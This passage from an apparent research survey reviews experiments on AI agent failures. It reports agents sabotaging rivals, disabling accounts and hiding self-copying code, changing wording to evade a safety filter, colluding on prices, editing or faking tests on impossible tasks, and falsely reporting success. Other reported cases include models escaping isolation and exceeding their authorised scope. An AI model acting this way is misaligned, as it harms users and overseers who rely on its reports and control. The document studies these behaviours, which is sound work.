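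Some of the repetition may be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. An investigator may have good reason to look at the same evidence twice, for example after forming a new theory. Counting every repeated step as a failure would exaggerate the problem, and a rule that ended runs at the first repetition would have stopped most of the successful ones.

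How a team is organised also affects which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, as Cemri and colleagues define them, require a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context. This is reasonable for steps in a common plan, but agents with separate contexts can still repeat themselves in conversation. The two base models that ended up listing local shops and offices had no shared memory.

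Cemri and colleagues tried to repair ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company. Clearer descriptions of each agent's role increased its success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of the program against the overall goal increased it by 15.6%. Neither change removed all the failures. People studied failed runs and changed the system before the next run, without having to watch the agents work.

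## Experiments that give agents incompatible or rival goals

Unlike agents that build a program together, the Claude copies in the first section's example of a conflict loop were working towards different results, because each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. Anthropic reported that experiment in an August 2026 study. The study's agents sabotaged each other over the program but fixed prices together in a market game.

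### Three translations of one program

In one experiment, three copies of a model were given conflicting tasks on the same Python backend, the part of a service that runs on a server. According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, one copy had to rewrite it in Go, one in Rust and one in TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend was on a fourth. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

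Each of these migrations would have been an ordinary job on its own. The server could probably have stored all three translations, but only one could replace the Python version. Suppose the Rust agent installs its translation and the Go agent then replaces it with its own. When the Rust agent checks its work, it finds its translation replaced and reinstalls it. The Go agent then finds that its own translation has been replaced.

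Neither agent has done anything hostile at this point, but each has evidence that somebody is interfering. Anthropic found that every model in the experiment quickly assumed the interference was deliberate. The agents began to defend their own work and sabotage their rivals', which gave the rivals more reason to assume the same. They went on to disable each other's accounts, run programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguise their own code, some of which could copy itself.

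Such programs make the conflict harder to stop. Once both sides are running them, the programs can keep undoing each other's work even when the models are idle. A cap on the agents' turns would stop the agents but might leave the programs running.

Some agents recognised that they were in a loop and considered ending it by force. One copy of Mythos Preview thought about taking away the other two agents' access. It described this as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless contest that would make the service unusable.

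The study has no comparison runs in which the agents knew about each other from the start, so it can't separate the effect of the incompatible instructions from the effect of not knowing about them. A one-line notice that two other agents had different orders might have prevented much of the sabotage, but it would not have settled which language to use.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes:

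- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going when the four hours ended.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two of the older models in the study, ended by force or never settled. Dozens were unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

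The results from the older models therefore give some support to the view that unattended agents get stuck by default, while those from the newer models count against it. Even with the older models, a run that ended by force was no longer a loop, because one side had won and two users had lost their work and possibly their access to the server.

The 98% figure describes only how the Mythos 5 runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first ended the conflict by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. These runs count as truces, just like runs in which the agents talked before doing any harm. Anthropic writes that Mythos-class models "often" lock others out before resolving the conflict productively, but does not give a number.

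The harm a lockout causes depends on who loses access and what they were doing. In the experiment, the agents that lost access were copies of the same model on a test server, and restoring their access repaired most of the harm. On a company's live server, the locked account could belong to a person doing urgent work. A truce may also be less voluntary if one party has just shown that it can remove the others. The high truce rate is good evidence that Mythos 5 rarely leaves such a conflict running, but weak evidence that it avoids sabotage.

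*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critique for people who build agent systems, adds that the percentages don't show how often conflicts begin in normal use, because the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrative rights. Those two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, though the experiment can still show how a conflict develops once it has begun. The critique also notes that Anthropic tested only Claude models and published a blog post without a formal paper or code.

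### Whose goals a truce served

In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised in messages attached to their code, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

This is close to the best that agents in their position could do. More work could not have satisfied all three users, so stopping saved resources, and the explanation gave people the information they needed. No user had a migrated backend yet, but each still had a chance of getting one. A request like theirs is useful only if somebody with authority over all three tasks answers it in time, because the user who asked for Go can't cancel the request for Rust.

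Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by TechRadar, says a human developer would have sent a colleague a message. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not put human developers in the same situation. Krell also says the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators afterwards. This may be true of other runs, but it does not fit the truces in which agents documented the conflict and asked for help.

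In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a tournament, agreeing to compare the program's speed in each language and keep the fastest version. The agent assigned to Rust proposed an objective test, while noting privately that Rust would probably win and that it should avoid appearing to choose measures in its own favor. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and dropped their users' instructions.

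A simple calculation shows why losing agents might accept an uneven contest. Suppose that three equally matched agents fight, that each has a one-in-three chance of ending up with its language installed, and that each pays a cost c in wasted effort whether or not it wins. Fighting is then worth

1/3 − c

to each agent. Any contest that gives an agent a better chance than this is preferable to fighting. If c is 0.2, an agent should accept any chance above about 13%, so a contest in which Rust wins 70% of the time and the others win 15% each still suits all three.

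The calculation leaves out the users, who did not agree to a contest. One may have asked for Go because their staff know it, which a speed test would not measure. A tournament gives only one of the three users what they requested, the same as a lockout. Its advantages are that it avoids further damage and leaves one complete program. If all three users worked for one company that needed any fast backend, the result might be what the company wanted, but the agents did not know whether that was the case.

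The critique concludes that the truce succeeded but the users' delegation failed, and it recommends checking the result by rules that the agents can't renegotiate. A coordinator with real control could have chosen one language before the work began, but naming a coordinator is not enough. In its game-building experiment, Anthropic told some groups that one agent was the chief executive, and this made little difference. The critique attributes this to the chief executive having no power to cancel work or manage a budget.

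### Conflict without conflicting instructions

Agents can fight over shared resources even when their tasks are compatible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an accident during the company's own use of Mythos 5. Agents were solving mathematics problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same working folder. They shared files and a request limit. Many shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own.

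Some of these agents wrongly believed that a safety filter was reacting to particular words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary. The monitoring system found one incident of this kind, and Anthropic describes such conflicts as very rare. Behaviour in real use also inspired the conflicting-tasks study, but Anthropic does not identify the case.

Agents can undo each other's work even when they share a goal. When Anthropic had a group of agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, they worked well on separate failing tests. But compiling the core of the Linux operating system was one large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. This kind of waste can happen whenever several agents change the same thing without dividing up the work.

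In groups of 80 agents building games, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared program and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted, and the agents often abandoned changes that conflicted. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. A higher acceptance rate can therefore come from agents avoiding each other instead of cooperating. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files.

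### The flooded job queue

In another Anthropic experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system that could handle only limited traffic. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

The incentive is easy to see in a simple model. Suppose the system accepts K jobs an hour, chosen at random from the requests it receives. If agent i sends rᵢ requests an hour and all the agents together send R, its expected number of accepted jobs is

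K × rᵢ / R.

An agent that doubles its own requests gets a larger share if the others do not react. If all the agents double their requests, every share stays the same and the system has twice as many messages to process. Once processing these messages takes capacity away from the jobs, K falls and every agent does worse. Agents based on the same model are especially likely to reach this outcome, because they tend to find the same tactic at the same time.

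Some jobs got through, so this was not a complete standstill. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system would have accepted from better-behaved agents, which makes the loss hard to estimate. Still, this failure fits the engineering view, because the system can limit how often each agent asks, or make an agent wait longer after every refusal, without a person monitoring the queue. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

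### When rivals agree, and when they do not

In the pricing experiment, the agents colluded instead of competing. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. This is a *Bertrand game*, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. If everyone charges 12 for something that costs them 10, a seller who drops to 11.99 takes all the customers. The others then have the same reason to undercut it, so competition should push the price down to about 10.

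With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. One told the others in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Repetition can make such an agreement stable. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of M in each round, and anyone who undercuts takes nearly all of M once, after which the others cut their prices to cost forever. If the chance of another round is always δ, keeping the agreement is worth

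(M/n) × 1/(1 − δ),

and breaking it is worth about M. Keeping it pays if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. With three sellers δ must be at least 2/3, and with eight it must be at least 7/8. In other words, the players must expect at least as many rounds as there are sellers, counting the current one.

When the researchers removed every direct channel between the agents, the agents used a public list to match prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but fierce competition would also produce identical prices. How far the prices stayed above cost would distinguish the two, but the study does not report this.

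The results were different in the prisoner's dilemma. In a common two-player version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents played repeatedly and could talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Similarity should have helped the agents here. If copies of a model always choose alike, none can defect alone, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each. They ended up with the worse outcome. Anthropic describes this game in one sentence and does not report the payoffs or the number of rounds, so the result is hard to compare with the pricing game. It does show that agents can fail to agree even when they can communicate and have a mutually beneficial option.

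The possible payoffs explain part of the difference between the pricing game and the fight over the backend. Every seller could profit by agreeing on a higher price, but the server could use only one language, so any final choice would disappoint two users. The price agreements served the agents' instructions well, at the expense of the imaginary customers.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, sets different models against each other, whereas Anthropic's rival agents were copies of one model. The Arena builds on Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent has to manage stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechFeed reports that the agent starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance, and that one run takes 3,000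 to 6,000 messages.

In the Arena, each model runs a machine at the same location. The models can email, trade with and pay each other. They know that their rivals are AI systems, but human names hide which model runs which machine. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the incentives resemble those of the Bertrand game.

Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Later models did the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report price coordination, decided that the rules did not forbid it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. On another occasion it declined to collude because doing so was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs concludes that fear of consequences explained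 such refusals more than ethics did, which suggests that enforced rules might deter collusion.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, even in a simulation, but later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization".

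Five runs are too few to measure how common this is, so the company ran 24 more business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The difference is suggestive, but more runs would be needed to establish it.

Colluding did not reliably help models win. Fable 5 finished last in its Arena runs, behind both the model that accepted its offers and the one that refused them. Agreements also broke down. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a July contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then immediately set its own price at $2.14.

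A seller could gain a lot by breaking the agreement. If customers buy 300 bottles and always choose the cheapest seller, three sellers who honour the agreement each sell 100 and earn $65. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent sells all 300 and earns $192, until the others respond.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Repeated agreements, betrayals and price cuts can form a cycle, but by the cost-and-progress test the businesses were not stuck. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, all far above the usual starting sum.

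Rivalry may have made the models behave worse in other ways. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports more pronounced misconduct in the Arena than in the single-player version, but the two are not fully comparable, because a model cannot form a cartel without competitors. The agents often knew they were in a simulation, and some used this to excuse what they did. They might be more cautious with real customers, or have learned habits that carry over.

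### Training and capability

Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced the lies, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds to training that taught Claude to run businesses and training that taught it to resist agents that tried to exploit it. Anderson says the behaviours disappeared after Anthropic removed this training from Opus 4.8.

The tests by Andon Labs support only part of this. Opus 4.8 no longer showed the deception and attempts to gain power that Andon Labs had seen in earlier Claude models, but it still fixed prices, though less often, and threatened price wars. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because successive models differ in many ways. Fable 5 and Opus 5 later colluded too, but this does not settle the question unless we know whether Anthropic had brought back the old training.

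*Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on Anthropic's own tests, reports that the model performed somewhat worse in adversarial situations and gives the removal of the training as a likely cause. In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Andon Labs offers another explanation for the poor results. At its highest effort setting, the model wrote so much reasoning text that the system had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and the model did much better at a lower setting.

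More capable models have not been consistently better at settling conflicts. Mythos 5 reached the most truces in the conflicting-tasks experiment, but *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's account of the results, puts Sonnet 5 second. It takes the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as a further sign that stronger models do not always settle better. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force sooner. It suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they did not consider the other agents' goals.

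Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying weights. Mythos 5 ended nearly all its conflicts over the backend by agreement, and Fable 5 started every cartel in its Arena runs. The settings differ too much to prove a common cause, but a readiness to bargain with rivals would help explain both results. That readiness is useful when three agents are wrecking a server, but it does harm in a market where three sellers are supposed to compete.

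Anderson sees a similar difficulty for developers. Training agents to cooperate may make them more willing to abandon their own task for a group's, while training them to resist exploitation may make them keep pursuing a goal when a person wants them to stop.

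## Experiments with goals that cannot be achieved

An agent can face an unreachable goal even without a rival. For example, a user might ask it to download a file from a site that no longer exists, or to write a program that passes two contradictory tests. No permitted action will succeed, so the best response is to stop and explain why. But an agent may repeat itself, drift to another goal, falsely claim success, or cheat. A false report of success can do more harm than repetition, because someone may rely on work that does not exist.

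### Repeating an easy step

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and some get stuck repeating one passage. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times.

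Looping depended heavily on *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, although the larger model it had learned to imitate looped in only 4%. If it had imitated that model perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues looked for the cause in what the smaller model had failed to learn.

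One cause is that going back is easier to learn than going forward. Suppose that at a certain point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and starts again 30% of the time. Starting again is the same action in every proof, so the student learns it easily. The correct step differs from proof to proof. If the student can't tell it apart from n − 1 other plausible steps, it has to divide the 70% among them, and each gets a probability of

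0.7/n.

With three plausible steps, this is about 0.23, less than 0.3. At temperature zero, the student will therefore start again every time, even though its teacher usually moved forward.

The researchers tested this with a small model trained from scratch to find its way through a simple network. A single link led from the start to a centre, and five paths led out from the centre, one of them to the goal. In the training examples, the teacher moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise went back to the start. Only the choice at the centre was hard, because every later point had one way forward. At temperature zero, the trained model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the right choice was easier to learn and the looping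 almost disappeared.

The other cause is that a model's errors persist over time. In a second version of the task, the teacher chose a path at random, followed it to the end, and started again if it was wrong. The student should have learned to give each path a probability of one fifth. It came close, but it gave some paths slightly higher probabilities, and these differences stayed much the same from one visit to the next. The most probable path was unchanged in 80% of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% if the errors had been unrelated. At temperature zero the student always takes the most probable path, so it kept returning to the same wrong paths and found the goal in only 44% of cases.

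A higher temperature raised this to about 99%, but helped less with the hard choice. In a variant of the first task where the teacher sometimes explored wrong paths, the student at temperature 1 still took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Training sometimes worked better than added randomness. When the teacher in the second task favoured paths it had not yet tried, the student stopped revisiting paths even at temperature zero.

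The small OpenThinker model looped on 51% of the hardest contest problems and 13% of the easiest, all of which had solutions. This suggests that it would loop even more often on impossible problems, where no step forward is correct and it can always restate a known fact. But Pipis and colleagues did not test this, and most providers advise against running such models at low temperatures.

### Drifting away from the job

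Agents in longer tasks can also give up a reachable goal because they think it is blocked. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the single-player simulation that later developed into the Arena described in the previous section. Each agent paid $2 a day, ordered stock by email and instructed a second agent to fill the vending machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

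The usual failure began with a delivery date. The agent would try to stock the machine on the morning the goods were due, but they sometimes arrived later that day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Some agents instead concluded that something had gone badly wrong:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.
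- Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
- o3-mini started describing its tool calls instead of making them, and did nothing for about 1,300 messages.

Sonnet had no tool that could close the business, so it had replaced a reachable goal with an unreachable one. The simulation answered each refusal with the same automatic instruction to continue. After Sonnet announced its "final response", the exchange went on for nearly 700 more messages, counting these instructions. A rule that ended runs when nothing had changed for long enough would have stopped the exchange, but only somebody who checked the stock could have told Sonnet that its goods had arrived.

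Full memory does not explain the failures. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling. Dollar scores also don't show how strange a run was. Sonnet's final worth averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Even its worst run, which sold nothing, kept $476 of the original $500.

Newer models do much better on the successor, Vending-Bench 2. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, against a previous best of $5,478. These amounts are not comparable with those from the first version, but a business that stopped trading after two weeks could not have earned them. The problems listed in the same summary are misconduct of the kind seen in the Arena, rather than confusion about deliveries. High earnings do not show how often an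 agent loses track of its task, and *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, notes more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

An agent that understands its task better may also be better at faking a result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might call for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires that 7 not be prime. The instructions told the model to follow the specification over the tests, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if it found a flawed test. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions.

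The researchers made 349 impossible tasks from repairs to real software and 103 from short contest problems. They made two versions of each task, one with the expected result of a single test changed and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. For the repair tasks, they also checked that neither the original correct solution nor an unchanged program would pass.

The table shows how often three models cheated on the repair tasks with contradictory tests. In the last column, the model could end the run by writing a set phrase to request human intervention.

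| Model | Standard run | With the option to stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Much smaller reduction |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks in which a single expected result was wrong, but on only 2.9% of the corresponding contest problems. The easier a repair task had been in its original form, the more often models cheated on the impossible version, whereas models in the mathematics experiment looped more on harder problems. To cheat on a large program, a model has to understand the code well enough to fool the tests.

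Claude models cheated mostly by editing the test files. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote programs that detected the test and returned the expected answer, gave different answers on successive calls, or redefined "equals" so that any comparison succeeded. Making the test files read-only prevents the edits but not the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

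Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the contest problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the repair tasks. The option to stop reduced cheating on the repair tasks much more than stricter instructions did, and it lowered performance on ordinary tasks relatively little.

Part of that effect may come from models having fewer chances to cheat. Objecting to a test did not end a standard run. The model received another report of failed tests and could submit up to ten times. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The set phrase gave the model a recognised way to stop and also took away its remaining turns, and Zhong and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

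### Cheating by newer models

More recent models cheat less on such tasks, but by varying amounts. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, such instructions lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24% to 31.6%.

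Whether an agent cheats on an impossible task depends heavily on what it understands success to be. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used contest problems from ImpossibleBench. Every agent was told not to cheat and could abort with an explanation. Of 60 GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone on problems with a faulty test, four cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did. The added sentence did not permit cheating, but the agents apparently took it to mean that passing the tests mattered most.

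Other agents' successes were even more influential. When the record of a team's work contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the Luna agents who saw it also cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. This may be because the record contained a working method even without approval. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although it could see an accepted cheat each time.

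An agent can refrain from cheating without asking for help. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, ran three models on seven of the ImpossibleBench repair tasks. Under strict instructions that the tests were frozen and outside the agent's job, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a human in all 13 runs that added no further information. With wording closer to the original benchmark, it did so in none of seven. Across all the set-ups, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two of 16 runs without added information.

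None of the models edited a protected test in these runs. When a forged message claimed that somebody had authorised the edit, Sol made it in two of seven runs with a full set of tools. Zhang's main measure counts only edits to the test files, and earlier OpenAI models often cheated in other ways, so the absence of such edits in Sol's ordinary runs is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports less favourable results. Seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts to a high score, and the researchers judged 57.1% of the runs to be cheating. A prompt about valid methods reduced the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The agents could have succeeded at these tasks without cheating, so an agent's restraint on impossible tasks may not carry over to possible ones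 with an easy shortcut.

Repeated failure may push a model towards cheating. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity associated with a task going badly. In three open models, this activity rose as failures accumulated, and on impossible or difficult coding tasks it rose in the turns before a model cheated. Reducing the activity moderately made a Qwen model cheat less, but reducing it further made the model misread failing tests as passes, so suppressing it is a risky remedy. In GPT-OSS-20B, the activity did not distinguish cheating runs from honest failures.

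*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats. Agents that are blocked from reaching a goal can therefore do effective harm as well as produce nonsense.

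OpenAI then built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement in the company's own test, but the incident also involved many agents sharing methods, and Vaid's results show that agents can behave much worse in groups than alone.

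### Reporting a success that did not happen

An agent whose work is not tested can falsely claim to have finished. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents whose download tool did not work. Instead of reporting the failure, some made up the file's contents, saved them under the expected name and told the user that the download had succeeded. Someone who checked only that the file existed would have missed this.

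False claims are also common when the task is possible. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the recorded state of the system and found rates of false success between 13% and 89%, depending on the model. The rates were higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after looking around only briefly. Language models acting as judges often missed the false claims because they relied on the claims' confident wording.

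Agents that neither cheat nor claim success may keep trying. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks that their tools could not complete. Agents that failed to notice this used two to five times as many tokens as those that stopped early, and open Qwen models were especially likely to persist.

### The commonest response, and why stopping needs a reward

No experiment has measured all five responses under the same conditions. On coding tasks with a visible contradiction and a clear ban on cheating, recent models now most often fail honestly. Of the 60 Luna agents working alone, 56 did not cheat, and Mythos Preview did not cheat on most of its impossible problems. But a model that fails honestly may still submit correct code that fails the test without telling anyone that the test is wrong. Some models, such as Opus 5.5, routinely report the conflict, while for others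 this depends on the instructions. Cheating becomes much more common when the instructions emphasise acceptance or when other agents have already cheated without consequences.

Training that rewards only completion discourages an agent from stopping honestly when a task is impossible. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if its work passes the check and 0 otherwise. On an impossible task, stopping gets 0, while a cheat that passes with probability c gets c on average, so cheating has a higher expected reward for any c above 0. A penalty for detected cheating can remove this advantage, but stopping still gets no more reward than trying the same thing again.

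Developers could pay the agent for stopping, but a fixed payment would teach it to abandon hard tasks. Suppose instead that it earns a only if the task really is impossible. Let b be the probability the agent gives to that, and s its chance of success if the task is possible. If cheating earns nothing, stopping is the better choice when

ab > (1 − b)s.

With a = 1 and s = 0.5, the agent should stop once it estimates that the task is more than one-third likely to be impossible. A larger payment lowers this threshold, so the agent would give up on more tasks it could have completed.

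Vaid's agents earned no reward during the experiment and their weights did not change, so the sentence about acceptance affected them as an instruction, not through training. Models that have learned to pursue accepted work would probably respond to it in this way, however. Developers could train an agent to stop without having a person judge every case. They can make tasks that they know to be impossible, as Zhong and colleagues did by changing the tests, and mix them with ordinary ones.

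## Cases from systems in use

Most of the loops described so far occurred in tests that researchers set up. For example, Anthropic gave its agents contradictory tasks, and the failure rates in MAST came from systems working on set problems. Cases from systems in use can show that similar loops happen when nobody has planned them. They are much less useful for estimating how often, because people write about strange runs more than ordinary ones, and nobody reports a loop they didn't notice. Some of the best-known cases also involve programs far simpler than a language model.

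### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how he found the cause by reloading the page and comparing the prices.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

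0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

which is a rise of nearly 27% a day.

Eisen's figures fit this rule closely. When a member of his laboratory first saw the listing, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, so under the rule bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million. Two rounds later, the rule gives $3,536,674 for bordeebook, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds after that, it gives about $23,698,700, and the recorded peak on 18 April was $23,698,655.93. Rounding in the two factors can explain these small differences.

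When any two sellers each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's, each round multiplies the price by the product of the two multiples. Prices grow without limit if that product is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the price would have halved about every 204 rounds.

Both sellers' rules can be satisfied only if both prices are zero. The two programs were therefore in a conflict loop, although neither seller seems to have wanted a conflict. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It may have hoped that its better customer ratings would attract a buyer, and it would then have needed a margin to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere.

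These were real businesses competing for the same customers, which is rare among the well-documented cases. But the price rose because one of them was willing to charge more than the other. If both had tried to be the cheapest, as sellers in a price war do, the price would have fallen. The case is therefore weak evidence about the effects of competition in general, though it is good evidence that two sensible rules can produce a bad result together.

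On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27059 times profnath's price, so one change at one firm was enough to end the spiral. Eisen inferred from the drop that somebody had noticed. By then he had understood the pattern for about a week and could predict the next price, but he controlled neither shop.

Starting from the corrected prices, the spiral would have taken about 51 daily rounds to reach its peak. A maximum price of $1,000 would have stopped it in the ninth round, but Eisen observes that neither program had such a sanity check. Even with the cap, the book would have stayed on sale at roughly ten times its corrected price, and a person would still have had to choose a sensible limit.

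### Bots that undo each other's edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, programs that repair links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive work. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted how often bots undid, or *reverted*, each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, compared with three for the average human editor.

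Bots also edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts, so the raw totals exaggerate the difference between bots and people. Tsvetkova and colleagues relied more on how the reverts unfolded over time. Bots were more likely than people to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. The researchers described these exchanges as sterile fights and thought they probably arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

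The finding attracted a lot of press coverage and a detailed rebuttal. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected a new set of reverts, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, and examined what the bots had been doing. One supposed fight concerned the article on relations between Japan and the United States:

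1. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title.
2. An alternative title that used to lead straight to the article now led to the old title, which led to the new one. Xqbot removed this detour.
3. Later that year, another editor took the spaces out again.
4. DarknessBot removed the resulting detour, which restored the link as it had been before Xqbot's edit.

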